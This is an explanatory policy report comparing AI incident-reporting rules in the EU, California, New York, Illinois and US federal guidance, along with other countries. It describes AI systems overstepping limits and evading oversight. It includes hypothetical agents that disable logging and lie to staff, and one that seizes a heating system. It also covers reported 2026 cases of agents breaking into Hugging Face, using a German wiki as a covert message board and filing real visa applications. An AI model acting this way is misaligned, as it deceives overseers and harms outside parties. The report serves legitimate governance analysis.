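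According to the Code's objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). Small companies should not count on lighter treatment, because although the preamble to the safety chapter allows for exemptions from some reporting commitments, none of the four measures under Commitment 9 contains one.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that breach the Act intentionally or negligently. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, according to Mondaq. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a formal request for information or gives a misleading answer.

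The AI Office sent its first such requests on 29 August 2026. One set, on safety, covered security, independent outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models once on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Mondaq writes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The office sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

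The monitoring questions matter for incident reporting because the Code's deadline starts only when a provider becomes aware of an incident, and a provider that barely monitors its models will rarely become aware of one. If the provider's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

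The AI Office still needs a way to learn of incidents that a provider does not disclose. Companies that build on a model can file a formal complaint if they believe its provider has broken the rules. Outsiders may also find an incident first, as independent researchers did with RubyGems. In 2025 the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel with an option to remain anonymous. They also supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, although they expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

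## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report *critical safety incidents*. This category is far narrower than the range of events the EU expects reports on, which includes a single death and the theft of a model's weights. All three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same four parts, almost word for word.

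California's law, SB 53, came first: Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. New York then amended its RAISE Act to match California's law more closely, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the two share one definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, describes it as modelled on the other two.

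### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's definitions, lists the same four kinds of event as SB 53:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
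- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, under several further conditions

The first three categories require actual harm. For stolen weights and loss of control, one minor injury is enough. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft under that category, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report it. The laws do not define "loss of control", so each developer must decide whether an agent that ignored one instruction was out of control or merely faulty.

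California's legislators chose this narrow scope deliberately. To answer opponents, they limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a hearing on 11 September 2025.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition of "critical safety incident". It also covers theft of model weights that leads to property damage or loss, and the model need not be above the compute threshold. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, but it does not change what the company must report.

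### When a risk is catastrophic

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would cross the threshold.

The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

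- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These routes exclude some very large accidents. Suppose a hospital group's software, built on a frontier model, gives 200 patients the wrong dose of a drug in one night, making them all seriously ill. The number of victims is four times the threshold, but the model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and a dosing error is hard to describe as murder or assault. The developer would probably not have to report the accident to any of the three states.

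The laws also exclude risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property damage doesn't include investors' losses, so a $5 billion fall in a company's share value after a cyberattack would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

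It is less clear how much harm the second kind of incident requires. If an agent carried out a cyberattack that did $400 million of damage before engineers stopped it, a state official could argue that a catastrophic risk had begun to materialise. The more natural reading is that it had not, because the relevant risk is defined as one of more than $1 billion in damage. On that reading, a developer would report this kind of incident only after a disaster that everyone already knew about.

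### Deceiving the developer

Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone is hurt, which makes it the most useful for early warning. To qualify, an event must meet all five conditions.

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to maintain its own software, and the model switches off a logging tool and tells staff that the tool is working normally. The false statement is a deceptive technique. If the model had openly noted the change instead, the problem might still be serious but not reportable.

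The model must also use deception against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Lying to a customer about a refund doesn't qualify, nor does lying to the developer about having checked a document's spelling. The wording does not clearly require the attempt to succeed.

The event must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If staff had built a test to see whether the model would disable its logging and hide the fact, they would not have to report that it did. As worded, however, the exception does not cover every test. It would not apply if a model deceived its developer during an evaluation of its mathematical ability, because that evaluation was not designed to elicit deception.

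The last condition, that the model must act in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to apply because the laws give no baseline for the increase and no method of measuring it. In the logging example, an engineer could argue that a model that hides its actions during routine work could also hide them during something dangerous, and that evading the developer's control is one of the three routes to a catastrophe. A company lawyer could answer that a missing log is weak evidence of a risk of 50 deaths. Both arguments are reasonable, and the company is the first to decide between them.

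The reporting sections of the three laws do not require a developer to keep a record of events that it considered and chose not to report, so an outsider may never learn that there was a decision to make. The National Law Review advises companies to document these decisions anyway.

### The four invented cases again

None of the four cases used earlier to explain the EU's definition would clearly require a report to these states. The death by suicide of the man who had talked with a chatbot for months is a listed harm, but it involved no theft of model weights, and a chatbot that answers its user is not obviously out of its developer's control. The biased hiring software harmed thousands of applicants, but not physically.

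The theft of the weights would be reportable only if it led to an injury or a catastrophe. If the thief used the model to destroy a hospital's records, the developer would have to report only once a patient was physically harmed as a result or the loss exceeded $1 billion. The incident in which the agent left its internal network and read a dozen public web pages would be reportable only if the agent had deceived its developer and met the other conditions of the fourth category. This emphasis on injury is also why lawyers could doubt that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under state law.

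### How the three laws compare

The three states' definitions are almost identical, but their procedures differ. The table draws on California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which sets out New York's reporting duty, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
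| Who reports | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| To whom | Cal OES | DIGIT | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
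| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Content | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether linked to internal use | Same four items | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description; the state's form also covers internal use |
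| Maximum civil penalty (large frontier developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Anonymised annual report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The event that starts the reporting period can matter as much as the deadline. Suppose an engineer reads logs at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 April 2027 which strongly suggest that the company's agent escaped its operator's control, took over a warehouse's heating system and burned a worker. A full review confirms this at 4 p.m. on Wednesday 7 April.

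Illinois requires the company to report by 9 a.m. on Thursday 8 April if the logs were enough for a reasonable belief. New York's deadline should be the same. But New York's act has two starting points joined by "or", so a company might try to count from Wednesday's confirmation and report as late as 4 p.m. on Saturday 10 April. As with the EU's Code, that reading would make the reasonable-belief wording almost pointless, and The National Law Review warns companies not to rely on it. Illinois avoids the problem because its act uses only the reasonable-belief starting point.

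California's deadline is 20 April if the company discovered the incident on Monday and 22 April if it discovered it on Wednesday. SB 53 does not define discovery. The EU's Code has the same ambiguity, but a two-day difference matters less under California's 15-day period.

If the agent is still running the heating system and other workers are in danger, the company has 24 hours from when it discovers the imminent risk, not from when the incident began, to tell someone who can help, such as the police or fire service. According to Infobae, DIGIT says on its website that this urgent notice does not replace the 72-hour report. SB 53 links its two deadlines with similar wording, so the same reading seems sensible in California, but DIGIT's explanation does not bind Cal OES.

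From January 2027, a developer that sells its models nationwide will probably follow the 72-hour deadline and send nearly the same report to all three states, though it could still wait until the fifteenth day to report to California.

### What a report contains and who can read it

A California report can be very short. For the warehouse incident, a developer might write: "On 5 April 2027 an agent running on our model took over a building's heating controls against its operator's instructions and burned one worker. This was a loss of control causing bodily injury. The model was not being used internally." That appears to cover all four required items.

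The notice leaves out which model was involved, why the agent did what it did, how long it was active, whether the same fault could recur elsewhere and what the company has done about it. All five appear in some form among the nine items in the EU's Code. The states also don't require a follow-up, though a developer that learns more "may file an amended report".

SB 53 forbids a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can be brief, but it would take a legal risk if it described a dangerous event as harmless.

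New York can ask developers for more information without passing a new law. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), DIGIT may consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. California legislators gave Cal OES no comparably broad power over what reports must contain.

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public records requests. Before passing a report to another part of government, Cal OES and California's Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York gives DIGIT more discretion, and requires it to consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General. These provisions name only public bodies as recipients, so they don't give the warehouse owner,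 or another company that uses the same agent, a right to see the report.

### Reports from the public and from employees

Each state must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. This could help when a victim notices an incident before the developer does, or when the two disagree over whether it qualifies as critical. The agencies must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so a public report might go unread.

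Outsiders would also struggle to recognise the fourth kind of incident, since usually only the developer can see its own monitoring, but employees are better placed to notice it. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing covered employees who tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a violation of the law, or about a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. California's legislators removed contractors from this protection while narrowing the bill, and New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

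### Summaries of risks from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if nothing has gone wrong. By default, they must do this every three months. In California a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois the authority has to agree to it.

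New York's Department of Financial Services currently wants each summary within 30 days after the end of a calendar quarter, according to The National Law Review. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

These summaries could tell officials about dangers that never become critical safety incidents. If an unreleased model repeatedly tried to get around its monitoring but injured nobody, the developer might conclude that none of the attempts met the fourth definition. An honest risk assessment should still take the attempts into account. But the laws do not require the summaries to list individual events, so officials may read only that the company assessed the risk and considers it acceptable.

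An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. Under the final version, developers send only summaries to Cal OES, in confidence, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

### Penalties and registration

The fines are small for a large company. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. Legislators reduced the bill's maximum from $10 million. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

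Only the state Attorneys General can bring these cases, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. A victim might still be able to sue under other laws.

New York and Illinois also require registration, which California does not. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Registration gives officials a named person to call when they hear of an incident from someone else, but it does not itself reveal incidents.

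Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. The audits will cover a developer's safety framework and public disclosures, which the act addresses in a different section from incident reporting. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor should at least check whether the developer follows its own procedure. The act does not expressly require auditors to check whether the developer reported everything it should have.

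All three laws allow a developer to follow a federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules if the state has designated that standard as equivalent or stricter. Both laws and guidance documents can qualify. If a state designated voluntary federal guidance, a developer that chose to follow it instead of the state's rules would have to comply with it, because noncompliance would violate the state's act. New York would still require copies of the reports.

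### Where things stand

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers. DIGIT, the new office that runs the portal, made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT by evaluating advanced AI systems independently and reviewing companies' safety frameworks with the office. On 17 November, New York's Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement.

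California has had reporting rules for almost a year, and the first of Cal OES's anonymised annual reports to the Legislature and the Governor is due in 2027. Cal OES must review every report that a frontier developer files, so the annual report should give some idea of how many it has received. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for the annual report and excludes anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. With so few frontier developers, Cal OES may also find it hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing which developer was involved.

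State officials are already considering what should follow SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, calls the law a first step and argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to the legal news service Law360 (Varona, 2026). These proposals do not change developers' duties until the Legislature acts on them.

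## What do the US federal government and other countries ask for?

No federal AI law requires developers to report AI incidents, but the *Key Practices* that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 describe in detail which incidents the US federal government would like them to report. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for AI test environments. Over the preceding summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems.

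The agencies' full term for such events is "SI control incident", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The executive order behind that wording covers official communications and non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov, so existing statutes still refer to artificial intelligence.

### Control incidents and near misses

A control incident happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has in place to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. It can happen during development, testing or ordinary use.

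The operator's policies can be implicit, which matters because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. Even if nobody had told the model not to apply for real visas, the practice copy implied that it shouldn't. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident, although nothing was hacked.

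It is less clear how serious an action must be to count as "significant". The agencies say that severity depends on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. They advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, so two companies could classify the same event differently. The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work.

The NSA's own press release (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". An agent that only switched off its operator's monitoring might not meet that description but would probably meet the guidance's formal definition.

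A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. For example, staff might notice an agent trying to open a payment system it had no reason to use, and stop it before it got in. A test machine mistakenly connected to the internet could arguably count too, even if no agent had used the connection.

### Why an attacker's instructions do not count

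An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies give two examples of actions that don't qualify. The first is an action caused by a *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The second is an action by an intentionally *backdoored* model, which someone has altered to misbehave when it encounters a particular signal.

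In the delivery van example, an engine that surges by itself is faulty, but one that surges because a thief presses the pedal is working properly. The remedies also differ. A developer might respond to a prompt injection by filtering what its agents read, whereas an agent that exceeds its task on its own may need different training or tighter limits. If companies reported both as control incidents, it would be harder to tell whether agents were becoming less controllable or attackers more active.

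In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot. A company that loses its customer records suffers the same loss no matter who instructed the agent. The developer also may not know on the first day whether an attacker was involved, particularly if it kept no copy of what the agent had read.

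Cases that mix instructed and uninstructed actions are even harder to classify. An attacker might tell an agent to copy one file, and the agent might then copy a password database without being told to. The agencies write only that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so a developer could reasonably report the database theft as a control incident and the file theft as a cyberattack.

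### The agent as source, the computer system as target

US law already defines a cybersecurity incident, in which the target is a computer system or its information. A control incident is one in which the source is an AI system. An agent that breaks into a supplier's server without instruction causes both, but if a criminal steals the developer's payroll files and no agent is involved, it is only a cybersecurity incident.

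An agent can also cause a control incident without any hacking. The agencies' examples include moving machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders without permission and making unauthorised financial transactions. A company that asked its security team to report only intrusions would miss all of these.

The two categories overlap because the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. An agent that ignores its operator's security policy could meet both definitions, even if it never leaves the operator's network.

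### Whom to tell

The guidance has separate practices for telling affected parties, the government and the public. The National Law Review describes each of them.

Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target. If an agent went through a web host's server to reach a bank, the developer should tell both companies. It should also give their response teams timelines, along with transcripts that record what the agent wrote and did. The bank's logs might show that an intruder arrived at 3 a.m., but the transcript could show what it was looking for. The agencies also want lessons to reach the other companies involved in building and testing the model.

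The Mitiga executive also complains more broadly that the guidance addresses organisations that train, evaluate or deploy agents, while none of the victims he lists was training or evaluating one when it was hit. The practice on affected parties partly addresses this, since it calls for developers to inform those victims, but it gives victims little help in investigating if they are not notified.

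Developers should first make any legally required reports to CISA or law enforcement. The agencies then invite them to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which systems it compromised.

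NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, distinguishes formal incident reports to a designated authority from an ongoing exchange of safety information. The voluntary reports are more like the ongoing exchange.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the practice on informing the public as sharing details "where appropriate, as early as feasible", but the National Law Review describes it as sharing them when and where required. The first version goes further than the law but lets developers decide the timing, while the second adds little to existing duties.

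The guidance could still gain some legal weight. The National Law Review expects the recommended practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the guidance's definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A developer that did not tell a victim about a break-in might have to explain to a court why it did not follow federal advice.

It is uncertain how much the government could do with the reports. CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Some critics fear political interference,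 though others think the arrangement could bring the centre more money and attention.

NIST plans further guidance, including an update to its main publication on responding to computer security incidents. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, writes that one part may cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another may cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST will also examine what information organisations need to share and report, but it has set no deadlines for this work.

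### The White House demand

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the task force declared that AI developers must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. This White House statement came a week before the guidance and used much stronger language.

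The Polish broadcaster RMF FM quotes the task force's statement in RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The task force called notification and repair a critical national security duty that was "not optional", and said it would not tolerate late reports. It also expected companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement.

This statement does not appear to create a legal duty on its own. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). RMF24 found no penalties for late reports in the statement, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that Axios's report of the demand did not specify how anyone would monitor compliance. "Immediately" is also hard to apply as a deadline because nobody has said whether it runs from the incident,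 its discovery or its confirmation.

A developer would still be unwise to ignore the statement, because the officials behind it have powers of their own. The task force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over deceptive practices, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. Whether an official could lawfully use a particular power to punish a late incident report is a separate question.

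The task force's promised reporting process does not seem to exist yet. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Michael in charge of designing a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer notes that the process has a broader scope than the guidance published the next day, because it includes attacks and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

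Two days later, Clayton was still describing the process as something to develop and mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This seems to conflict with the earlier claim that reporting was already a duty. The task force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported the start of its work on 16 October, so the recommendations should be due in the first half of February 2027.

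Michael said on 4 November that the task force would publish all the laws and regulations that apply to US AI companies within "the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such a list could clarify existing duties but not create new ones. That month, the task force also urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post by the software company Emergent. Unless agencies formally adopt that advice, developers have little assurance that a candid report will not be used against them. Even if agencies do adopt it, state attorneys general and injured customers could still sue.

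*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reported on 4 December that a further meeting with AI companies had set dates for other commitments. The companies are to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent oversight committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. These commitments come from a voluntary accord that Trump and the companies signed in September. Auditors might find incidents that a company missed, but hiring them does not give the company anywhere to report those incidents.

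### Bills in Congress

Only Congress could impose a general reporting duty that clearly binds developers nationwide. The main proposals differ in who they cover and how they would affect state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July 2026, matters most for its effect on state laws. The original text would have blocked new state reporting rules, but according to the sponsor's November summary, more protective state laws would survive. If they do, a developer might have to follow both a federal rule and New York's 72-hour deadline.

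Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to report "major safety incidents" to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators, who would regularly review each developer, would have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours, a deadline that does not apply to developers. The evaluators' reports would give officials a source of information other than the developer and could warn them before an incident happened, whereas developers would have to report only after one.

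The draft would override some state laws on incident reporting. Anthropic published the ideas behind it in June, in a framework that covers only developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. For example, a start-up with a very large model, $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget currently has to report critical safety incidents to California. If Congress kept the framework's limit and overrode California's reporting requirement for all developers, the start-up might not have to report to anyone.

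As of 5 November 2026, this was an early, private draft that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. Anthropic would be subject to the resulting rules, so it has an interest in how they are written.

A narrower Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. A developer with no military customers would not have to report under the bill, even if its AI agents broke into a hospital's computer systems.

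None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 40 in the House.

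Wiblin, a podcast host who favours stronger AI regulation, sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win majorities that large. He is less hopeful about a strong standalone AI bill, because Trump opposes binding regulation. Supporters could instead attach a reporting clause to a bill Congress has to pass anyway, such as one that funds the government.

### Existing cybersecurity reports

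Developers can already report cyber incidents to CISA, whose *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* asks every organisation that "experiences" one to do so. That wording suits the victim of an intrusion better than the company whose AI agent carried it out. If an agent broke into a web host, the host would plainly have experienced a cyber incident, but the agent's developer might have had no intrusion on its own network.

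A 2022 statute will make some of these reports mandatory once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, would require covered companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. It too covers incidents that a company suffers, so it would not create a general duty for companies to report what their agents do to others.

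Defence contractors must already report cyber incidents involving certain defence information, or the systems that hold it, within 72 hours of discovery. *Report a Cyber Incident*, a page from the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), lists what they should include, such as the type of compromise, the method used and the outcome. If an AI developer kept such defence information on a server and an agent copied it elsewhere without permission, the developer would probably have to report. This duty would not apply if the same agent filed visa applications.

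### The UK, China, Canada and Australia

The UK has no statute that requires model developers to report AI incidents. Its AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. UK data protection law does require organisations that control personal data to report many breaches within 72 hours, whether or not AI was involved.

China has binding rules that are closer to serious-incident reporting. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reviews them as a possible basis for emergency preparedness, beginning with the Interim Measures for generative AI services of August 2023. These measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers must also report users who use their services for illegal activities. The reporting duties therefore cover illegal content and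 conduct, rather than loss of control over an agent.

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an agent that a company was still testing internally. Separate rules, in force since 1 November 2025, require network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. These rules could apply to an AI company whose network was attacked, but they are not specific to AI models.

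Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required companies to notify a minister if a high-impact AI system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, leaving Canada with no AI-specific reporting duty for model developers. Companies must still report breaches of personal information that create a real risk of significant harm.

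The Australian government considered mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing laws. Those laws include duties to report serious data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure. The duties fall mainly on the organisation that holds the data or runs the infrastructure, and that organisation may not know that anything has happened. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia of a 2026 breach 84 days after it occurred.

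## Did developers have to report the agent incidents of 2026?

California officials said that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to do so in the EU, but OpenAI told the European Commission about the break-in. New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect.

OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board that spring. Nobody has shown that this did measurable damage, so it is even less clear whether OpenAI had to report it.

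### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) traces the problem back to May. Agents in training began using an internal software service as a message board on 12 May, and one agent reached the internet on 26 May. OpenAI had not allowed either. One of its teams noticed both in late May, but the leaders who handled the problem in July did not know that the message board existed.

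On 4 July the agents' activity brought the internal service down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed testing how well its models could hack. Dubach, a blogger who relays Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. By then the agents had run code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They had also taken control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI cloud company.

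Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's alert came on 19 July and concerned unusual activity on its own network, which its staff connected to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the agents lost access.

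OpenAI also contacted law enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, according to KQED. European Commission officials said the company had informed them before its public announcement. They called this a voluntary briefing, according to Financial Express, and said they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally".

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results, exchange answers and leave notes for later agents. Four researchers counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, the agents made backups when a moderator began removing pages in June.

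The researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and published their findings on 4 September. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries a Reuters report, cites two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier but kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. Four people also said some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said the claim about its lawyers was false.

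OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting *misalignment*, meaning unintended behaviour by AI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency* (2026). Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report from the company.

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states that outside researchers, not OpenAI, found the activity. The researchers were the first to publish it, but if OpenAI's officials knew of it "weeks" before 4 September, they may have known before the researchers did. That would be awkward for OpenAI because the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

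| | Hugging Face | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Agents in production systems, 11–13 July | 11 May to 2 July |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | Outside researchers, in late August; OpenAI officials reportedly knew already |
| When OpenAI knew | Made the connection on 20 July; saw related activity in late May | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources |
| When the Commission knew | Before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July | By 7 September; exact date undisclosed |
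| When the public knew | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | 4 September |

### Was the break-in a critical safety incident?

Arnold and Llerena apply the state definition to the Hugging Face break-in one condition at a time. They quickly rule out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident because no one was hurt and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

That leaves a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might have been deceptive, since they had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But perhaps the agents had simply used every means they could find. Nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

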